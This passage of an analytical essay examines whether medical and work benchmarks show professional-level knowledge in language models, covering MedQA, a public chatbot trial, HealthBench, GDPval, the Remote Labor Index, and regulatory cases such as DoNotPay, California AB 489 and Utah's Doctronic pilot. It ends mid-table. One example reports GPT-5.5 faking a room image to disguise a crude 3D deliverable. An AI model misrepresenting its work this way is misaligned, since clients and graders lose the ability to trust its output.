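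If a model's knowledge is two standard deviations above the average doctor's, the doctors' results predict a quality of +0.4. But if its other skills are three standard deviations below average, its actual quality is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The prediction then has the wrong sign, even though the exam measured the model's knowledge perfectly. A model could also be better than doctors at some of the other skills, because it doesn't get tired, and then the prediction would be too low.

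The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. We can't get them for models from the mortality studies, because every doctor studied had been through medical school and supervised practice. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) make the same general point about testing models with exams designed for doctors in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*.

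### MedQA scores and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether a model that answers a MedQA question correctly gets real cases right when they call for the same knowledge. They used questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten doctors' notes that had the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. A question with the answer "pneumonia", for instance, would be matched with ten patients whose doctors had written down pneumonia. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matched cases.

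The first three columns of figures below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them. If a model gets a share *m* of the questions right, and its accuracy on matched cases is *α* after a right answer and *β* after a wrong one, then its overall accuracy on real cases is *mα* + (1 − *m*)*β*, which can be solved for *β*.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, question right (*α*) | Real cases, question wrong (*β*) |
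| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

All seven models did worse on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues note that *α* is not much higher than overall accuracy on real cases, and conclude that a correct answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients. That comparison understates the relationship, because overall accuracy includes the cases whose questions the model got right. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. PMY MedLlama was right about 45% of the time when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 9% of the time when it had not. For five of the seven models the gap was at least 17 percentage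 points. An answer to a MedQA question is therefore some evidence of whether the model knows something it can use on a patient's notes. A correct answer supports the claim that the model knows some of the subject, though most of the models still failed on more than half of the cases whose questions they had answered correctly.

MedQA does much worse when models are compared with one another. Across the seven models in Alaa and colleagues' table, the correlation between accuracy on MedQA and accuracy on real cases is −0.06, practically zero, although they describe it as modest. GPT-4 had the second-highest MedQA score and the second-lowest accuracy on real cases. With only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the study can't establish that MedQA rankings are useless, but its data from this hospital don't support relying on them.

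Several features of the study could have lowered the scores on real cases for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge. MedQA questions come with a list of options, which the hospital notes lack. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which may have been caution or a problem with the prompt. The notes also contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The matching was rough, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, since two patients can have the same diagnosis and otherwise little in common. The study also judged answers against what the hospital's doctors had written, which will sometimes have been wrong or one of several reasonable choices.

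The models in the study are also old. The best current models score well over 90% on MedQA, and repeating the study with them might give quite different results. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such comparisons themselves and publish only the results, so that patients' records never leave the hospital. This would be an inexpensive way to get criterion evidence for a benchmark.

Few designers of medical benchmarks have collected much evidence of this kind. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. Only 38% used highly realistic clinical scenarios, and 54% came with a convincing analysis of whether they covered the medicine they claimed to. The designers had done nothing about contamination in 88% of the benchmarks, and in 91% they had no way of testing whether a model can tell when it is unsure, as doctors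 must. A language model produced the first round of ratings and three researchers in language technology corrected them, so the percentages are approximate. Practising doctors might have judged realism more harshly.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a doctor, or instead of seeing one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial of how well this works. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in autumn 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they thought might be the cause.

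Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four others, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models wrote when a participant asked the questions.

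| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of their answers. Participants who used a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

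Hardly any of the failure to identify the condition was due to missing knowledge. Given the full scenario, the models alone identified it 94.9% of the time on average. The rate was about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with participants, usually because the model never got the important facts, and roughly another 34 points lower in participants' final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

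The models were worse at choosing a course of action, getting it wrong 44% of the time even when they had the whole scenario and worked without a user. Accuracy fell by only about another 12 points when they worked with people. The models could say what might be wrong with a patient but were poor at judging how urgent it was. This is a gap in professional knowledge or judgment, not a failure of communication, and the 94.9% figure alone does not show it.

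The participants were only partly responsible for the communication failures. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, because they don't know which symptoms matter, and a good doctor asks. The live clinical-skills test was partly meant to assess this skill of taking a history. The models also made some clear mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who did that would have failed at part of medical practice, however good their exam results.

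Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, to see whether exam scores would have predicted how well people did when using them. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Scores on the questions were largely unrelated to how people did. The comparison is noisy because there were about 24 questions per scenario on average, which gives a standard error of eight percentage points at 80% accuracy, but a strong relationship would probably still have been visible.

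Simulated patients gave little more warning of how poorly real people would do. When another language model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

The trial counts against the claim that these three models were fit to advise the public unaided. It doesn't settle whether they had professional-level knowledge of the conditions, though their results when tested without participants mildly suggest that they did. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. All three models are now well out of date. Newer ones may ask better questions, but as Bean and colleagues point out, higher exam scores would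 not show that they do.

### Models that do better than doctors

Other studies have had much more encouraging results. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) tested AMIE, a Google system trained to interview patients. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text message. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of quality. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26 aspects, including some related to bedside manner.

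AMIE had to get the facts by questioning the patient, which the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did badly. Its success suggests that developers can train a model to take a history. However, the conditions favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely diagnose strangers by text message and actors who have rehearsed a case are more orderly than most patients. The study supports the claim of professional-level knowledge and a somewhat broader claim of skill in using that knowledge in conversation. It can't support claims about anything that requires a physical examination.

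Brodeur and colleagues, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, compared OpenAI's o1 with doctors on several tasks. The 2025 version added fewer than 80 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Using what was in the record when each patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, about two thirds of the time. Two experienced doctors working from the same records did so about half the time. These were ordinary, untidy records of the kind that Alaa and colleagues' models had struggled with, and nobody had written them as a test. The result is therefore better evidence of professional-level knowledge than any exam score, although the sample is small. The model was only giving a second opinion from written records, so it did not have to decide what to ask or care for other patients at the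 same time.

The largest reported gap is in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025). The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the test-taker has to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 to simulate several doctors, was about 80% accurate, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

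Those doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, although they would do so for a baffling case at work. The journal also publishes cases because they are unusual, and failing to identify a very rare disease unaided does not make someone a bad general practitioner. The result shows that the system's knowledge of hard diagnoses is well above professional level, but not how it would handle a month of routine cases such as sore throats and back pain. GPT-5.2's failure on an easy physics question is a reason not to assume that the system has the easier medical knowledge too.

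### Doctors working with a model

Doctors have often improved only slightly when using AI, less than we would expect if models know as much as these studies suggest. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. They cite another in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, while the model alone beat both groups. The doctors did not make full use of the AI's knowledge, much like the members of the public in the trial.

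Trusting the model more is not a complete answer, because the model is sometimes wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 doctors who assess skin conditions in their work. Each made 16 pairs of decisions, for 736 pairs in all. The doctors did not know that for some questions the model's answer or the sources it cited were incorrect. They became more accurate overall, but they also adopted some of the model's errors. In the pool from which most of the questions came, the model was right 86.4% of the time, so a doctor who always agreed with it would do well on average but would be wrong about roughly one patient in seven.

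Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. The best-known study is a joint one by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o and ran in the background, checking the clinician's notes at certain points in the visit and showing a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at the advice after a red signal before going on, but they still made every decision.

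Independent doctors reviewed records from a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, among clinicians who had the tool. This is good evidence that the tool improved decisions, though some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes, since the reviewers worked from written records. The study does not yet clearly show that patients were healthier as a result. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later reported that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

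The Penda study supports the fourth claim, fitness to do the work, but only for checking a trained clinician's notes. It does not show that a model is fit to run a clinic. The study also found that the benefit depended on how the tool fitted into the visit and on managers encouraging clinicians to use it. GPT-4o was one of the three models in Bean and colleagues' trial, where it did not improve the public's choices and left people worse at naming their illness. Its medical knowledge was much the same in the Oxford experiment as in the Nairobi clinics, and its exam score would have been too.

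## Tests built from professional work

Most of the obstacles that keep licensing bodies from watching candidates do real work don't apply to language models. A model can attempt a copy of a job that a professional has already finished, so no client suffers if it fails, and it can attempt hundreds of such jobs in a week. Several groups have therefore built tests from professional work to avoid basing claims about such work on exam questions.

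OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the closest of these tests to an exam. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 health scenarios, which cover 26 specialties. The model being tested replies to a conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, marks the reply against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should and should not contain. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, uses tasks that experienced professionals based on their own work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished projects bought from freelancers. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses past projects from more than 250 experts and checks most of the results with scripts.

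| | Who chose the tasks | What the model produces | Who grades it | Headline number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Doctors working with OpenAI | A reply to a health conversation | GPT-4.1, using doctors' rubrics | Points earned as a share of points available |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | A report, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file | Experts in the same occupation, who compare unlabelled work by the model and a human expert | Share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good |
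| Remote Labor Index | Researchers, from work that freelancers sold them | A whole project, such as a 3D model or a video | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote | Share of projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them |
| Agents' Last Exam | Industry experts, from projects they had completed | The files that the project called for | Mostly scripts, which compare the files with a reference | Share of tasks with full marks |

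The same percentage means something different on each test. A score of 60% on HealthBench means that the replies earned 60% of the available points, not that 60% of the replies were good enough to send to a patient.

### Current scores

On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025, or six out of 240. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects. The standard error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise of this size. But part of the rise comes from better equipment. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

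OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state-of-the-art in professional work. That claim compares the model only with other models, and in Anthropic's table GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance projects.

GDPval scores were much higher from the start. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025). For later models, developers and commentators often cite a variant, GDPval-AA v2. Vellum lists scores on this variant of 1853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5. These points can't be converted into a share of tasks on which a model matched an expert, so they can't be compared with the 70.9%.

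OpenAI has also built a harder medical test, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it when running in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In about a third of the examples, doctors had deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, which makes the lead more impressive. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists completeness and communication among the qualities these tests assess, alongside accuracy, so a doctor's short, correct answer can lose points to a system's more thorough one.

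Agents' Last Exam had the lowest scores relative to what it was designed to measure. In June 2026 the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Newer models would probably do better, since Fable 5.2 has more than doubled Fable 5's result on freelance projects.

### Whose work the tasks represent

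GDPval's task selection comes closest to a practice analysis. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay where at least 60% of the work was digital. Task writers, who had 14 years of experience on average, matched their tasks to a federal database of the work done in each occupation. Other experts in the occupation rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness.

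Those ratings show that individual tasks were typical of the job, which in Messick's terms is evidence of relevance. They don't show that the tasks together cover the job. Patwardhan and colleagues left out much of a lawyer's or nurse's ordinary week, because they excluded work that involves communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or personally identifiable information.

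The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, mainly from the online marketplace Upwork. They fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including game development, product design, architecture, audio and video. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. They argue that the index is much closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks were. The evidence supports this, since the projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and the distribution of times matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

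But freelance projects are not a sample of licensed practice. A solicitor doesn't need to be able to animate an advertisement for a tree surgeon, for example. A model's result of 41.3% is therefore weak evidence that it has or lacks knowledge of law or medicine.

Agents' Last Exam is the broadest of the four, covering 55 fields, but it accepts only tasks whose results someone can check against an observable standard. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters," for example, in favor of a task that asks for a copy of an existing game. This restriction makes the scores more reliable but excludes cases in which two good professionals would reach different answers and have to defend them.

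*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua and Na, 2026) found a related gap in GDPval and two other work benchmarks, which evaluated only part of the work product that the task required. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that designers face a tradeoff, since tasks that experts write specify their requirements most precisely, while tasks built from real workspaces reproduce more of what happens when someone delegates a job.

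### Depth, breadth and clues in the brief

Messick's trade-off between deep tasks and broad coverage is severe here. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours, and grading one comparison takes over an hour. The set that human experts graded has 220 tasks, only five for each occupation. Suppose that a model would match the experts on 70% of all the tasks in an occupation, and that each of the five gives a clear success or failure. The standard error for that occupation is then

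√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. For all 220 tasks it is about three points. The overall rate is fairly precise, but as with MMLU's average, it answers a question about 44 occupations at once. Someone who wants to know about one of them has five tasks to go on. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, which reduces the effect of one unlucky attempt or one harsh grader. It can't reduce the effect of which five tasks happened to be in the set.

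Agents' Last Exam has 1,490 tasks, or about 27 per field. They come from 960 distinct jobs, so some tasks are variations on the same job. One manufacturing exercise accounts for 18 tasks, each with a different workpiece, and a model that can machine one piece can probably machine several others. Only about 150 tasks are public.

A realistic task can also contain clues that the real job would not. GDPval's instructions specify where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context for itself.

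This result matters for claims of professional knowledge because a professional's first job is often to decide what the question is. In GDPval, an expert with 14 years' experience has usually already decided this. HealthBench has a milder version of the same problem. A reply can earn points for asking the patient for missing information, but the test ends there, so it does not show how the model would use the answer.

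### A serious error and many small merits

HealthBench grades each answer by adding up points from a rubric, so a strength can compensate for a mistake. Each rubric entry is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of medical searches, counted a median of 12 entries per answer. About 70% of the entries described content to include, and 30% described content to avoid.

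Suppose a father asks how to treat his four-year-old's fever with paracetamol. One model writes a long, helpful answer but recommends ten times the correct dose. Another gives the right dose and the danger signs in plain language, and stops there. An invented rubric might score them like this:

| Rubric entry | Points | Long answer, tenfold overdose | Short answer, right dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
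| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks about other medicines containing paracetamol | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks how long the fever has lasted | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that fever is usually harmless | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −10 | −10 | 0 |
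| **Total out of 40** | | **22 (55%)** | **20 (50%)** |

The long answer scores higher even though the rubric gives the overdose the largest possible penalty. If the first entry had only required the answer to recommend paracetamol, and the rubric had no penalty for an overdose, the long answer would have scored 100%.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show that unforeseen errors are a problem. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. They scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

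The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one in 59.9% of pairs. A result of 50% would mean that the rubric did not distinguish between them. On HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two entries per question instead of eleven, the result was close to 50%. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, a dose a hundred times too high left the score essentially unchanged. Clinicians agreed that wrong doses mattered, but the rubrics detected them less often than most other errors because nobody can list every wrong number in advance.

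The experiment is limited because the errors were artificial and nobody had verified that o3's original answers were free of mistakes. It shows that a high score is weak evidence that a model doesn't make such errors, but it doesn't show how often models make them.

Agents' Last Exam often prevents this kind of compensation with a gate, a condition that the work must meet to score any points. For example, a machining plan that would make the cutting tool collide with something scores zero, however accurate the rest is. With a gate for unsafe doses, the long answer about the fever would score zero and the short one would keep its 50%. But a gate works only for errors that its author has foreseen. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In the tied pairs they tested, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in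 55% of the original answers.

A human expert who judges the whole piece of work can notice an error that nobody predicted. GDPval uses such experts, but its headline number doesn't show how serious an error was, because a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one both count as a loss. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses called about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so at most 0.61 × 3%, or nearly 2%, of its work was catastrophic. For a licensed profession, that share may matter more than the win rate.

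### How far graders agree

Two experts comparing the same pair of GDPval deliverables agreed 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of their ratings. Random disagreement of this kind pulls a win rate towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

The experts also rewarded some qualities unrelated to knowledge. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults and other errors, and selected the best of four attempts. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points, though neither change gave the model new professional knowledge. Presentation is part of doing a job well, so a work test can fairly count it. Its effect on the score is construct-irrelevant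 variance only if someone cites the score as evidence of knowledge.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed much more often, 94.4% of the time, but this figure is less impressive than it looks. In 2025 they rejected nearly everything. If two evaluators each accepted 3% of projects at random, they would agree

0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%

of the time. The published figure therefore can't show that evaluators recognise good work when they see it. Now that a model passes on 41% of projects, agreement by chance would be only about 52%, and a new measurement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

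Doctors often disagree about HealthBench answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments and found that doctors split on 22.5% of cases, most often when the answer was borderline. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained very little of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the scenario left out relevant information. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two doctors' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where the maximum score is 1.

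GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another, which is a reasonable defence of using it as a grader. Its random errors will largely cancel out over 5,000 scenarios, but a consistent bias won't. The Center for AI Safety found a large bias of this kind in a model grader it built for the Remote Labor Index. It had adjusted the grader to match human verdicts on older models' projects, but the grader was far too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% passed by human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

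For example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. To discover this, a grader has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes computer skills that many agents lack.

The model grader still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Model graders may therefore be good enough to decide which of two systems is better, but a claim that a system matches professionals on a certain share of tasks needs human graders, even if model graders agree closely with one another. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), by Sachdeva and Boudol, nine models rating hate speech agreed well with one another on some questions even though they used the answer scale in ways that made little sense. The models also differed systematically from people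 in how severely they rated.

### When a model passes the exam and fails the job

A model may answer 95% of medical exam questions correctly but complete only a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of that gap reflects a difference in subject matter. Even when the subject is the same, work also requires tools, files and persistence, so a model may fail despite having the knowledge.

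In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 inside several harnesses, the software that lets a model operate a computer. It got full marks on 20.5% of tasks in a harness called OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, although its knowledge was the same in both. Many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index were also mundane. Of the deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete.

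This explanation doesn't account for every failure. Sun and colleagues classified one system's failed tasks and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. The categories don't quite establish this, because a system may choose a poor method when it can't operate the software that a better one requires. Still, a professional is supposed to know which method a job requires, so some of these failures are probably evidence against professional-level knowledge.

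Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking the model short questions about the facts and methods that each failed task required. If the model answers correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to use it; otherwise, the exam it passed had missed something the work requires.

Success is easier to interpret. An AI cannot produce a correct set of accounts with a test-taking trick such as picking the longest of four options, so good work is better evidence of usable knowledge than a good exam score. It is evidence about the whole system, including any search engine the system used, which is reasonable because professionals look things up too. But success on a long project does not guarantee success on a short one. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take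 a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

An employer can avoid many of these problems by testing a model on its own work, to its own standard. The research group Epoch AI did this with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3%, because an employee has to do acceptable work on nearly every task, including those a benchmark designer would have left out.

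## Claims of professional ability before regulators: DoNotPay and AI in health care

An employer such as Epoch AI can test a model on the employer's own work before relying on it. Someone with a parking fine or an expired prescription usually can't, and has to rely on the seller's claims. Regulators therefore have to decide what a seller must show before advertising professional ability, or before using AI for work that normally requires a licence. So far, exam scores have played almost no part in their decisions.

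### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a complaint against the company in September 2024. According to the FTC's summary of the case, DoNotPay said the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, write contracts, prepare complaints for small claims court and challenge speeding tickets. The complaint alleged that the service was not designed to operate like a human lawyer. According to the FTC's announcement of the final order, the complaint also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's documents and advice met a lawyer's standard, and had hired no lawyers to check them.

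The first allegation is that the advertising was false, and the second is that the company had no good reason to believe it. The second could be true even if the letters were excellent. Because DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying either allegation, no court examined the letters, and the case is not evidence of their quality.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, lasts for at least 20 years. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and email customers who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them about the settlement. The company may not claim that a product operates like a human lawyer, or performs a professional service like a professional in the field, unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. The order defines professional services broadly enough to include accounting and medicine, as the FTC confirmed in a reply to a commenter, so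 it would also apply if DoNotPay advertised an AI accountant.

### Would a bar exam score be enough?

The order accepts tests, studies and other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field, but does not mention exams. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known. DoNotPay must keep for five years any test or complaint that contradicts its claims, which makes it harder to run ten tests and advertise only the best one.

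A bar exam score like GPT-4's would meet some of these conditions. Lawyers write the questions and the profession accepts the results, though for human candidates who have been to law school. The order also requires evidence for the particular claim. One claim it lists is that the service applies the law to a subscriber's own situation, which a bar exam doesn't test because it supplies the relevant facts. A company with only an exam score could probably advertise that its model passed the exam, but not that the model works like a lawyer.

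More suitable evidence would be a study in which lawyers assess a sample of the service's letters alongside letters by human lawyers, without knowing which is which. This is roughly how GDPval works. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if the assessors find no serious errors in *n* letters, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A hundred letters without a serious error are therefore compatible with an error rate of about one in 33. The order sets no minimum sample size and leaves that to the standards of the profession.

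The order binds only DoNotPay. But the FTC brought the case under a general law against deceptive business practices, so other companies that advertise an AI lawyer or accountant have reason to expect the same questions. Regulators would have to judge claims like DoNotPay's by observed performance.

### California's AB 489

California's Assembly Bill 489 (AB 489) deals with the narrower claim that someone has a licence. In 1980, the state began to ban people from claiming to be doctors, nurses or therapists without the proper training and certification, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Those laws explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, and had no provision for chatbots that claim to be nurses.

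AB 489 applies the bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that they may not use terms that falsely imply a health care licence, either in advertising or in what the AI says and does. The state's licensing boards can take action against them. The California Medical Association and a labour union, SEIU California, sponsored the bill, according to a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 489*. Doctors have an obvious interest in protecting their titles, but patients do too. The Assembly passed the bill by 79 votes to none. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) records that the governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

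Under this law a high exam score is no defence. A model breaks the law if its output implies that it holds a doctor's licence, however much or little medical knowledge it has. The rule makes sense because a licence means that a doctor has trained under supervision as well as passed an exam, and that a board can take the licence away.

How the law applies to a phrase such as "doctor-level" is less clear. An exam score alone would be hard to read as a claim to hold a licence, but a licensing board might reasonably object to "your doctor-level assistant" even if the developer had exam scores to support the phrase.

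### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than California by allowing AI to do some medical work. Since 2024 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive rules temporarily for companies testing AI products. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, allows the start-up Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state promised not to take enforcement action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company kept to the terms.

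Patients first prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database of dispensing records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

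Doctronic's proposal relied mainly on a comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, rather than on an exam score. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its first diagnosis matched in only 81%. The treatment plans therefore agreed in at least 91 of the 95 cases where the diagnoses differed. Many minor illnesses get similar treatment, but this also suggests that agreement on treatment was a lenient test. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. More importantly, the study leaves a gap in what Messick called generalizability, because urgent care is mostly about new complaints, and deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug is a different task.

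The agreement deals with the gap through supervision. A doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review a sample of 5–10% each month.

If doctors found no serious errors in the early phases, the true rate could still be about 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. The later sampling measures common errors well but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in ten of them. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time.

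### How often doctors agreed with the AI

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the trial's first five months. According to the article, the trial was still in its first phase in August 2026. The last column is calculated from the others.

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Doctor agreed | Disputed, as a share of all requests |
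| --- | --- | --- | --- |
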